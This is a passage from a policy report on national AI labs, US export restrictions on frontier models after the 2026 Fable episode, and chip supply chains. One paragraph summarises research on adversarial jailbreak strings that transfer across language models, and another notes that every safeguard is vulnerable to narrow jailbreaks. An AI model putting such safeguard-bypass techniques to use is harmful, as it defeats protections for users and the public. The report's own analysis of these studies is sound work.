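Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). Britain's safety institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but that expertise gave the country no say in whether British users could keep the model.

The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He urged the United States to share the technology and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. Andrea Renda, a researcher on AI policy in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset".

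They mostly tried to regain access to advanced American models. Diplomats described a plan to give access to "trusted partners", which could have been countries or companies (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, argued that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Such a plan would have widened access but left the US government to decide who received it.

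Some party politicians instead called for AI sovereignty. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among them. These politicians agree on little else, so support for a European lab may survive a change of government.

None of this visibly shortened the cut-off. The models came back after Anthropic had satisfied the Commerce Department.

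### When a second supplier matters

Winter-Levy sorts the possible futures for middle powers into four scenarios, based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the frontier premium. Fast progress with a large premium is "Chokepoint World", and the table below matches the other names to the remaining combinations. The last column is an inference from the two variables, not part of Winter-Levy's analysis.

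| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | What another supplier would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | A real check, but only from a lab near the frontier |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | A real check, with more time for a new lab to catch up |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Not much, since good alternatives already exist |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Slightly lower prices |

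In Chokepoint World, labs learn to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and the gap between American and Chinese models grows. Winter-Levy sees June's restrictions as an early sign of how Washington would behave in such a world.

The same lag means a larger capability gap when the leader improves faster. A follower seven months behind has 82% of the leader's useful capability if that capability doubles every two years, but only 45% if it doubles every six months. A follower that is good enough today could therefore become a poor substitute if progress sped up, even if it stayed seven months behind.

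A second supplier is most valuable, and hardest to build, in the two scenarios with a large premium. Winter-Levy thinks control of a scarce step in the supply chain would help a middle power in almost every future. If so, a country can gain bargaining power without building a lab.

### Leicht's objection to fast followers

Leicht's essays describe a dilemma for governments considering a national AI champion. A merely good model won't protect anyone if the best systems matter enormously and Washington keeps them for itself. If the best systems matter less, fast followers are enough, but then a country can probably buy what it needs from several sources and has little need for its own champion. Leicht told Reed (2026) that every strategy short of building a frontier model is a bet that things will turn out well.

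The safety argument for more labs has a serious problem, because a lab close to the frontier is the best check on American power but also adds the most pressure to race. A lab a year behind adds much less pressure but may not be much use in a crisis.

The events of June 2026 partly support Leicht's argument. The order didn't cover Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also stayed on sale. Users who had lost Fable could still use these models, so a weaker European one would have added nothing for them.

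However, a follower can be useful without matching the leader. Leicht distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI: the supplier may raise its prices, ration its service or cut the country off. A follower reduces the first risk. Suppose a hospital gets €100 of benefit per case from the best model and €80 from a follower's model that costs €10. The hospital would pay at most €30 for the best model, because above that price the follower's model would be the better deal. Without an alternative, it might pay up to €100. If the follower's model is worth only €30 per case, the leader can charge up to €80. The follower still limits the leader's price, but by less as the best model's advantage grows.

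By the same numbers, a government that would lose €20 of benefit per case in a cut-off will concede less to avoid it than one that would lose the full €100. A free open-weight model as good as the national follower's would limit the loss equally well, and Chinese labs already publish several. A national follower is therefore an extra check only if the government distrusts Chinese models or expects their developers to stop publishing them. Leicht thinks the developers might stop once other countries depend on the models.

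A follower also limits how long a cut-off can do harm. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A hospital that loses access to a model can wait for a follower to match it and then carry on as before, but a team defending a bank can't wait, because attackers' tools are improving too. Leicht told Reed that in research, a lead of a few months in finding a new material may not matter if the factory takes two years to build, but the lead could compound as testing and production speed up.

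Leicht accepts part of this. Among other things, he proposes that European allies could keep a company like Mistral as a shared fallback, alongside secure data centres for the most sensitive uses. He worries more about what governments do to protect a national champion once they have one. They may push their own offices and companies towards worse software, or put off other plans for years because the national lab says things are going well.

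A follower might also fail in the emergency it is meant for. Followers save money by copying and distilling frontier models. If American labs closed off their models, a follower that relied on them would fall further behind just when its customers needed it most. A government that pays for a fallback should therefore check how well the lab can work without the leaders' outputs, as well as how its current model scores.

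### Do labs in different countries make different mistakes?

Suppose two labs each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault in their own model. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one model is sound, compared with 90% if the labs always make the same mistakes. This helps a country that needs one model it can trust. But independence also raises the chance that at least one model is dangerous from 10% to 19%. If a single dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe, adding a second, independent lab makes catastrophe more likely, unless that lab can detect or contain the first lab's failure.

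The limited evidence available suggests that models' mistakes are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different developers and designs. These were ordinary test questions, so the result doesn't show that the models would fail in the same dangerous way.

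Some safety faults carry over from one model to another. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made small open models answer harmful requests. The same strings worked on 66% of attempts against Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% against Anthropic's Claude 2. They worked especially well on OpenAI's models, perhaps because one of the open models was trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, labs that distil a leader's model may copy its weaknesses along with its skills. However, all of these models are old, and the targets all came from American companies.

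Direct comparisons of safety methods between countries are scarce. Within the United States, the leading labs' methods look similar. OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters while the model is answering, monitor for misuse, and pay outsiders to attack the model and its safeguards. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. A new lab would find it easier to adopt these methods than to invent others.

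Labs differ in what they allow, so Hugging Face could turn to Z.ai's model in July when Anthropic's refused to help. This is a benefit of having more than one centre, but it came from a more permissive policy rather than a different way of making models safe, and an attacker could use that policy too.

New methods seem more likely to come from labs that aren't trying to catch up. Bengio's non-profit LawZero, in Montreal, is working on AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own. Leicht considers such projects long shots. His proposed frontier lab for middle powers, which he estimates would cost $500 billion, would copy the structure and technical approach of the leading American labs, because no other approach has reached the frontier yet. If governments reason the same way, their labs will add rivals but not much variety. A country that wants variety might get more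 of it by funding safety research than by building another general-purpose lab.

A government doesn't need a competing national lab to form its own judgement of a model. In June, one government decided that a jailbreak of Fable was intolerable. Officials in London or Tokyo might have disagreed, and they could have formed that opinion by testing Fable.

### Rival states and power at home

An alternative supplier weakens good restrictions as well as bad ones. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that a government willing to block a model for its hacking skills could also forbid companies from fully automating AI development. If a lab in another country offered the same capability, users could switch to it, and American labs would object that the rule only helped their rival. Whether that is a loss depends on how well the US government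 uses its power, and in June it acted hastily on weak evidence.

A darker objection is that several powerful systems under rival states could lead to war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the usual argument for a national race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work. The argument assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps enough to disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. But a rival that believes this has a reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. According to the paper, the danger is avoided only if the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win the race itself.

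The last of these complicates the case against more centres. A state with a strong lab of its own may feel less need to attack another state's, but only because it expects to win the race, so it races instead. Adding rival states could also create more rivalries, from one between two states to as many as ten among five. The real number would be much lower, because most of the middle powers now considering a lab are American allies, and it is hard to imagine France attacking an American data centre. A French lab might worry Russia more than it would worry the United States.

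Katzke and Futerman don't think a race is inevitable. In their view, each state would prefer that nobody raced and will race only if it expects others to, so reliable verification could stop them all from racing. If AI improves gradually, nobody gets a decisive advantage and much of the reason for a pre-emptive attack disappears. Their argument is therefore strongest in an extreme version of Chokepoint World, the scenario in which Leicht's case for building a frontier lab is also strongest.

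A lab that checks a foreign government's power can also increase its own government's power. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controls superintelligence could escape the normal limits on a democratic government, and that a race makes this more likely because it encourages speed and secrecy. Leicht's plan would partly address this risk because several governments would fund the lab and each would appoint a senior official to deal with it. It would be hard for any one country to use the lab against its own citizens without the others noticing. But the plan also calls for a very powerful leadership group and close support from national security agencies, so it would still rely on a small number of people.

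A country could lose a check on government surveillance if the state owned the lab. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and go to court when the government retaliated. Private companies can't be relied on to protect civil liberties, and another American lab might have accepted the same contract. But the managers of a state-owned lab answer to the government, which can replace them if they refuse to help with surveillance.

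## What public money for national labs has produced

Several governments have paid for national models since 2023, but public money has not yet produced a frontier lab outside the United States and China. It has produced labs that trail the frontier, some of them surprisingly good for the price. Funding terms also matter for safety, because a government can demand tests and incident reports in return for its money.

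### State budgets beside American spending

Comparisons of national AI spending often mix private investment in AI companies, government budget commitments, and companies' capital spending on data centres, chips and other lasting equipment. Companies sometimes pay for this equipment with investors' money, so adding private investment to capital spending would count some of that money twice.

Brookings cites an estimate from Stanford University's AI Index that private investment in American AI approached $286 billion in 2025. That was more than 23 times China's reported $12.4 billion, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. Brookings puts the expected 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $700 billion, much of it for AI.

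State budgets elsewhere are far smaller. South Korea's contest to build a national model has a total budget of about $350 million (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026, *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*). The government has earmarked 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) for a separate frontier programme next year (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The EU and its members offer up to €10 billion for as many as seven AI "gigafactories" (very large data centres). But Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm EU commitment at only about €1 billion, which Brussels expects member states to match.

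| Public programme | Public money | Time the five American companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's national model contest | $350 million | 4 hours |
| EU gigafactories, firm EU money plus an equal national share | €2 billion | 29 hours |
| South Korea's frontier programme | $3.5 billion | Less than 2 days |
| EU gigafactories, maximum | €10 billion | 6 days |

The table overstates the disadvantage for a lab that only wants to follow the leaders. American capital spending also pays for the machines that serve customers, and training one good model costs much less. Kan and colleagues estimate that South Korea's Motif Technologies, which has fewer than 30 people, spent about $15 million on computing for its Motif 3 model, including experiments. They rank it above the best American open-weight models. Any rich country could afford that, so the spending gap is a clearer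 barrier to matching Google or OpenAI than to building a useful model.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to judge them about every six months, each time dropping the weakest team and giving that team's resources to the others. In the first round, as Kan and colleagues describe, the state rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from two of the teams, SK Telecom and Naver, for the other three to use. It also spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news and broadcasts that all the teams could use. It offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

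The ministry wanted a model with 95% of the performance of the world's best, but by August 2026 every team in the contest was well short of that. The top entry, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the leading American models scored 61 to 63. A team would have needed more than 57 to meet the target, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). The other three teams scored 37, 35 and 31 (Han and Kim, *Second Round of Dokpamo*, 2026).

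The ministry then eliminated Motif. The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points in the contest, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG AI Research shrank to 4. Motif did worst in the expert review and in trials by professional users and members of the public. Kan and colleagues call the result baffling and point out that the users knew which company had made each model, which may have favoured well-known companies. The ministry replied that a national model has to be useful in factories and public offices. A contest that gives most of its points for usefulness and plans puts less pressure on teams to race than one that rewards the highest capability.

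The rules also required teams to train every component themselves, though they could copy a foreign design. In January the ministry disqualified Naver's team for using parts of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to process images and sound. Naver said it could replace those parts at any time. Teams had to publish what they built, and all four released their newest models in July.

South Korea's ambitions rose after Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026. The deputy science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said officials and companies agreed that global competition had entered a completely different phase. The planned frontier programme has about ten times the contest's budget. It would spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data. Companies would have to match the state's money. The government would buy shares, perhaps in a new company that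 several developers would jointly own, instead of giving grants.

A jump at the American frontier thus helped persuade South Korea, a follower, to spend much more. Race models predict this kind of response, but South Korea's target is less alarming than one would expect from the budget. Nam says the aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models, which trail the American ones. If the programme achieves only that, South Korea will have a stronger fast follower.

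The new competition is open to companies outside the current contest (Jie, 2026, *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*), so Motif may get another chance. The current contest will continue, and Lee reports that the ministry expects to choose its two finalists in February 2027. Separately, a fund that combines state and private money plans to invest more than 10 trillion won ($7.55 billion) in AI-related sectors next year (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors*). That investment covers much more than national models, and because part of it is private, it shouldn't be counted with the state budget.

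### Europe, Japan and the Gulf

France has paid for only a small part of Mistral. The company's largest funding round of 2025 raised €1.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, led the round, and the French state investment bank Bpifrance was among the smaller investors. Mistral has also used Leonardo, a public European supercomputer, and sells to the French armed forces. As a minor shareholder and customer, the state has less control over Mistral than it would if it owned the company.

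The EU's most direct attempt to fund a model is the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which offered the winner free use of up to 2.5% of the EU's supercomputing network for a year. In return, the European Commission asked for an open model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters (*Turning strategy into action*, 2026). JUPITER, the network's largest machine, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and 2.5% of those would be 600. Even if the whole network had four times JUPITER's capacity, the winner would get the equivalent of at most 2,400 chips.

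In June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build a model in all 24 official EU languages. Its *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) promises performance "at the forefront of global AI capabilities", an ambitious goal for so few chips. Germany's innovation agency SPRIND is running a €125 million contest to build three European frontier labs. It planned to start with ten teams and two years of support. An equal split would give each team €12.5 million, slightly less than Motif's computing bill.

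The gigafactories are much larger, but they are data centres without a lab attached. Under the tender, governments promise to buy computing time, which is meant to attract more than €20 billion of private money. If all seven sites open at the minimum size Open Future reports, they will have 600,000 advanced chips in total. Bids were originally due on 12 November, but some member states needed more time to approve their budgets. *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, now gives deadlines of 3 December for one group of sites and 4 February 2027 for the other.

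Britain considered building a state model early on but decided against it. In *Against Comparative Advantage*, a former member of the government's Foundation Model Taskforce recalls that the group thought "BritGPT" would be a poor use of taxpayers' money. The taskforce became Britain's safety institute instead. Three years later, a private British company, Cosine, announced Lumen Sovereign, a model it plans to train on the public supercomputer Isambard-AI. BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and other large companies have signed memoranda to help shape it. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, pledged £400 million for sovereign compute at the same event. The memoranda are not orders, so Cosine still has to show that the companies will pay for the model.

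Japan has chosen a narrower goal by backing Noetra, since Japanese manufacturers have data on robots and factories that American labs lack. Japanese press reports in December 2025 put planned state support for a national model company at about ¥1 trillion over five years, which would be more than South Korea's frontier programme, though over a longer period. Noetra's planned cluster would have nearly three times as many chips as South Korea's. Noetra's success would mostly be in factories, so it might add little competitive pressure on labs building general-purpose frontier models.

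In the Gulf, states own the model builders outright. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns HUMAIN, which develops Arabic models. *Against Comparative Advantage* says these models are based on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. In early 2026 HUMAIN also invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI, nearly the cost of South Korea's programme. The investment bought a small stake in an American lab and did not create a new competitor.

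The United Arab Emirates had the most promising start. In 2023 its government-funded Technology Innovation Institute (TII) released Falcon 180B, then the largest open-weight model. TII's later models were much smaller. A university in Abu Dhabi pursued some of the same goals with K2 Think, a reasoning model released in 2025, but built its first version on a model from Alibaba.

The programmes that have released a general-purpose model differ widely in how close they came to the frontier:

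| Country and model | State's part | Computing power | Position on release | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: Falcon 180B (2023) | Paid for the institute | Up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips | Between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Weights, with limits on commercial hosting |
| Switzerland: Apertus (2025) | Paid for the universities and supercomputer | Up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips | About level with a Meta model 14 months older | Weights, code and training data |
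| South Korea: Motif 3 (2026) | Lent chips and paid for data | 768 Nvidia B200 chips | 47 on the index, against 63 for the leader | Weights |
| France: Mistral Large 4 (2026) | Small investor and customer | 10-megawatt cluster | 26 on a later, harder index; 60 for the leader in November | Weights |

Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built the Apertus model so that anyone could examine how they had made it, and did not aim for the frontier. Chatham House describes the project's goals as auditability, support for many languages and independence from foreign companies. The universities had more than 20 million Swiss francs for their wider AI programme, plus time on the supercomputer. Apertus is of limited use to someone who wants the best coding agent, but researchers can trace its behaviour back to its training data, which they can't do with Claude or Gemini.

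### South Korea's steel industry

In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against building a large steel industry. The country had little iron ore, few skilled steelworkers and a small domestic market, and the nearest large market, Japan, had the world's most efficient producer. The US Export-Import Bank then refused to lend to the Pohang Iron and Steel Company, now POSCO, but South Korea built the mill anyway. *Against Comparative Advantage* recounts that by 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the most efficient steel producer in the world, and that by 1985 its costs were below those of Japan's Nippon Steel.

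The essay uses this history to argue that a country's comparative advantage, meaning what it can produce relatively cheaply, depends partly on its past investments. A poor first model could therefore be the start of a good industry. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) instead advises most economies to invest where they already have an advantage and rely on trusted partners for the rest. POSCO shows how that advice can mislead, since a country's existing advantages are a poor guide to what it could learn to do.

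POSCO's success doesn't show that such investments usually work. Nigeria began its Ajaokuta steelworks in 1979 and has spent billions of dollars on it, but it has never produced steel on a commercial scale. POSCO also had help that national AI labs may not get. Japan, then the industry's leader, supplied money, equipment and engineers. American AI labs, by contrast, are trying to stop outsiders from distilling their models. Chinese labs publish theirs, but a country that insists on building everything itself gives up some of this help. South Korea's contest, for example, disqualified a team for using Chinese parts.

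The frontier also moves much faster in AI than it did in steel, where a mill can produce a standard product for decades. An AI model can fall behind within months. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a budget that would pay for a frontier model in October 2026 would cover only about a sixth of the cost by March 2028, a year after South Korea's programme is due to start. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University also told Lee that the national contest had originally aimed at the frontier, but that the frontier had since moved.

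A latecomer can catch up even when a technology is advancing quickly. Samsung entered the memory chip market in 1983 with a design licensed from the American company Micron, and within a decade it was the largest maker of DRAM, the main kind of memory chip. It had to keep investing through several generations of chips and years of losses. The UAE's Falcon suggests that a lab can fall behind without that persistence. TII got near the frontier in 2023 with only a few thousand chips, but did not keep up as the cost rose.

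POSCO could also win customers by selling ordinary steel more cheaply than its rivals, whereas a national lab with an ordinary model has to compete with Chinese open-weight models that cost almost nothing to obtain. Brookings thinks these models weaken the commercial case for another general-purpose model. The lab would need either customers who care who controls the model, such as hospitals or armed forces, or a state willing to cover its losses.

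*Against Comparative Advantage* recommends that national labs improve the best open models and provide a fallback if a country loses access to American ones, rather than compete with OpenAI or Google. The steel story supports that goal better than it supports building a new frontier lab. Motif has shown that a country can cheaply build a good model that trails the frontier, but staying at the frontier would take a much larger budget that grew every year.

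### What funders asked for in return

South Korea's ministry did consider safety in its contest. The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reports that one benchmark, worth 15 of the 100 points, tested overall performance, safety and reliability in a Korean setting, so the safety tests alone could count for less than 15. The ministry also praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. But a team could make up for a low score in these areas with points elsewhere. There is no public evidence that the contest required a written risk framework, outside testing before release or incident reports. The announcements of the frontier programme don't mention such conditions either, although the ministry had not yet published its application criteria.

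South Korea already has an institute that could do the testing. By August it had evaluated 42 domestic and foreign models, but none before release, and the country had no legal or institutional channel for companies to submit models in advance. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that the ministry did not answer when asked whether it would create one. The institute's first published evaluation was of a model from Kakao, a company outside the national contest (MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025)). The contest's requirement that teams publish their models makes the lack of testing before release a bigger problem, because nobody can recall published weights if testers later find a fault.

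General safety law may apply where the funding terms do not. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to assess and reduce risks for models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. If a B200 chip costs $3 an hour and does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, Motif's $15 million bought less than a fifth of that number. At the same speed, the 10,000 chips in the frontier programme could reach the threshold in about four months. The Act's duties would then start to apply to publicly funded models as those models became more dangerous.

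The EU may have a similar gap, because its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk only if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Suppose each chip EUROPA receives can do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A year of training on 600 chips would fall just short of the threshold, while a year on 2,400 would reach about three times the threshold. The Act's strictest duties therefore might not cover a model that the Commission is funding and presenting as frontier AI.

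The Commission could remove the doubt by making testing and incident reports a condition of the computing time. Its two announcements of the Grand Challenge specify the model's size and openness but mention no such condition. The gigafactories' stated aim is technology that complies with EU standards on "data protection, safety, security, and ethics", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. This broad aim gives little indication of what would happen if a lab using the machines trained a dangerous model. The Commission will also be regulating a lab it supports.

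Funders have required openness more consistently than any other condition. Openness lets outsiders study a model and stops a company from keeping the whole benefit of public money, but it also lets anyone remove the model's safeguards. For a model at Apertus's level of capability, that risk is small because more capable open models are already available. The balance would change if a national lab reached the frontier while its funder still required it to publish the weights. A funder could instead make publication depend on the results of safety tests.

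Some of the labs have made safety promises that their funders didn't require. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral, Naver, TII and the Emirati company G42 were among 16 companies that promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Naver and G42 published theirs by the deadline, a summit in Paris the following February, but Mistral and TII did not. Mistral has since signed the EU code of practice, which requires a framework for models with systemic risk. Naver's framework didn't help it in the South Korean contest, which it lost because its model used Alibaba components.

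Britain got a different safety benefit from its early decision not to build a model. Its taskforce could spend its money and researchers on testing companies' models instead. Britain's institute, unlike South Korea's, now tests some leading models before release.

Officials use the language of a race to justify public money. After the second round of the contest, Ryu said South Korea had strengthened its position among "the world's three leading AI powers". The European Commission wanted the Grand Challenge to close a "strategic gap" and produce a model that outperforms the best systems on a range of tasks. Henna Virkkunen, its digital chief, said EUROPA would show that Europe can "match the best while staying true to our values".

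But these governments talk mostly about catching up and avoiding dependence, and seldom about winning. Chatham House found that only the United States and China sought to dominate the frontier, while other countries wanted security, economic growth, better public services or models that suited their languages. It reports that South Korea's lead AI strategist described the investments as a way to escape the "neo-imperialism" of the American-Chinese race. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has justified the new programme on more practical grounds, saying the country needs a frontier model to respond to cyberattacks.

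A national lab can look threatening to other countries even if its purpose is defensive. Bego (2026) warns in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that closer ties between governments, armed forces and domestic AI companies could increase distrust and divide the world into competing blocs. Other governments would have to guess less about a lab that published its risk assessments and let foreign institutes test its models. South Korea is well placed to ask its frontier company to do both, since it plans to buy shares in the company and pay for most of the company's chips.

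## How more host countries affect control of chips and data centres

South Korea's planned frontier programme would spend most of its money on Nvidia chips, so even a partly state-owned lab would depend on an American supplier and American export policy.

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, very few companies can make chips, suppliers can refuse to sell them, and officials can count them.

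### From lithography machine to data centre

The supply chain for AI chips has several chokepoints, steps with so few suppliers that they can block everyone else. One is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips need machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Chatham House considers this a source of bargaining power for the Netherlands. But ASML buys mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, and gets its light source from a subsidiary in California.

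Chip factories also need Japanese materials such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to form circuit patterns on a chip. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips, mostly to American designs. Each of these chips needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly, and only three companies make this memory in large volumes.

| Step | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
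|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands, with key parts from Germany and the United States |
| Materials and other factory tools | Shin-Etsu, JSR, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research | Japan and the United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and the United States |
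| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Data centres | Many companies and governments | United States, China, Europe, the Gulf and elsewhere in Asia |

A new lab in Seoul or a new data centre in Qatar changes only the last row. China is trying to build its own version of what the other rows list, but the middle powers now funding labs mostly buy from the same few companies, so one company's troubles can unsettle a whole region. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, Gulf governments worried that Washington might become more reluctant to approve chip exports, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. Nvidia had reappointed Huang by the end of the month.

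### From the diffusion rule to the rules now in force

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule on "AI diffusion" that divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries, including the Gulf states, each got a quota equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, with higher limits for approved data-centre companies. The rule would still have let compute spread, but only within limits the US government had set in advance.

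The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule. More than a year later, the worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations, but officials enforced it only for certain countries and companies, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). A 2023 rule also stayed in force. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, it requires a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to Singapore or the Emirates.

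The US loosened its chip export policy towards China in January 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The revision let officials consider sales of some advanced chips to China case by case. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) cites a congressional committee's finding that the government approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), these entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" in the records, so they don't show how many chips China received.

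In November 2026 the rules tightened again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main changes, in force since 19 November:

1. Exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country.
2. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

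The first change closes a large gap, since a Chinese company that can't import a chip could otherwise rent one in Malaysia without any smuggling. The second responds to what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those five countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American policymakers are also looking into Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, because some of the chips may have ended up in China.

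Each new host country adds ports, resellers and data-centre operators for officials to check. If 1% of a shipment of 300,000 chips disappeared, the missing 3,000 would be nearly four times as many as South Korea's Motif used to train its best model. That could sustain a useful fast follower, but not a frontier lab. Leicht estimates that a new frontier lab for the middle powers would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips over four years. Leaks are therefore a bigger threat to efforts to keep capable models from particular buyers than to a limit on the largest training runs, at least while frontier models remain this expensive to train.

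### The Gulf deals

The Gulf states have money, land and energy for very large data centres, but they don't make advanced chips. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, centred on G42's 1-gigawatt Stargate cluster. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

Washington has since approved chips for three Gulf countries:

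| Country | What Washington has allowed | Who may receive the chips |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in November 2025, then exports without a licence from July 2026 | G42, its affiliate Core42, government agencies and eight American companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips in November 2025 | HUMAIN |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 | 100,000 for the national company QAI and 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate |

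The Qatari figures come from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). A week after that deal, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026).

These numbers are all permissions or plans, and the number of chips that have arrived could be much lower. HUMAIN said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Nearly a year later, it and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000, on sites of up to 84 megawatts, with work due to begin in the last quarter of 2026. At the same power per chip, the 35,000 that G42 could originally buy would use only about a ninth of Stargate's power capacity. Shipments to the UAE have probably become harder to track since July, because exports without a licence leave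 no approvals to count.

An exporter can use the Emirati exemption only if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The exemption for government agencies doesn't extend to state-owned companies or contractors. G42 and Core42 will lose their place on the list on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or obtain a new approval. An American export-control officer works in the UAE. The Qatari deal has rules on physical access, remote access and the identity of customers.

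Supporters of the deals can point out that G42 began removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei in 2023. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following year. Chips also age quickly, and a host that breaks the terms may lose access to the next generation. Chatham House sees the Emirates as a valued partner that traded full technological independence for privileged access to American AI.

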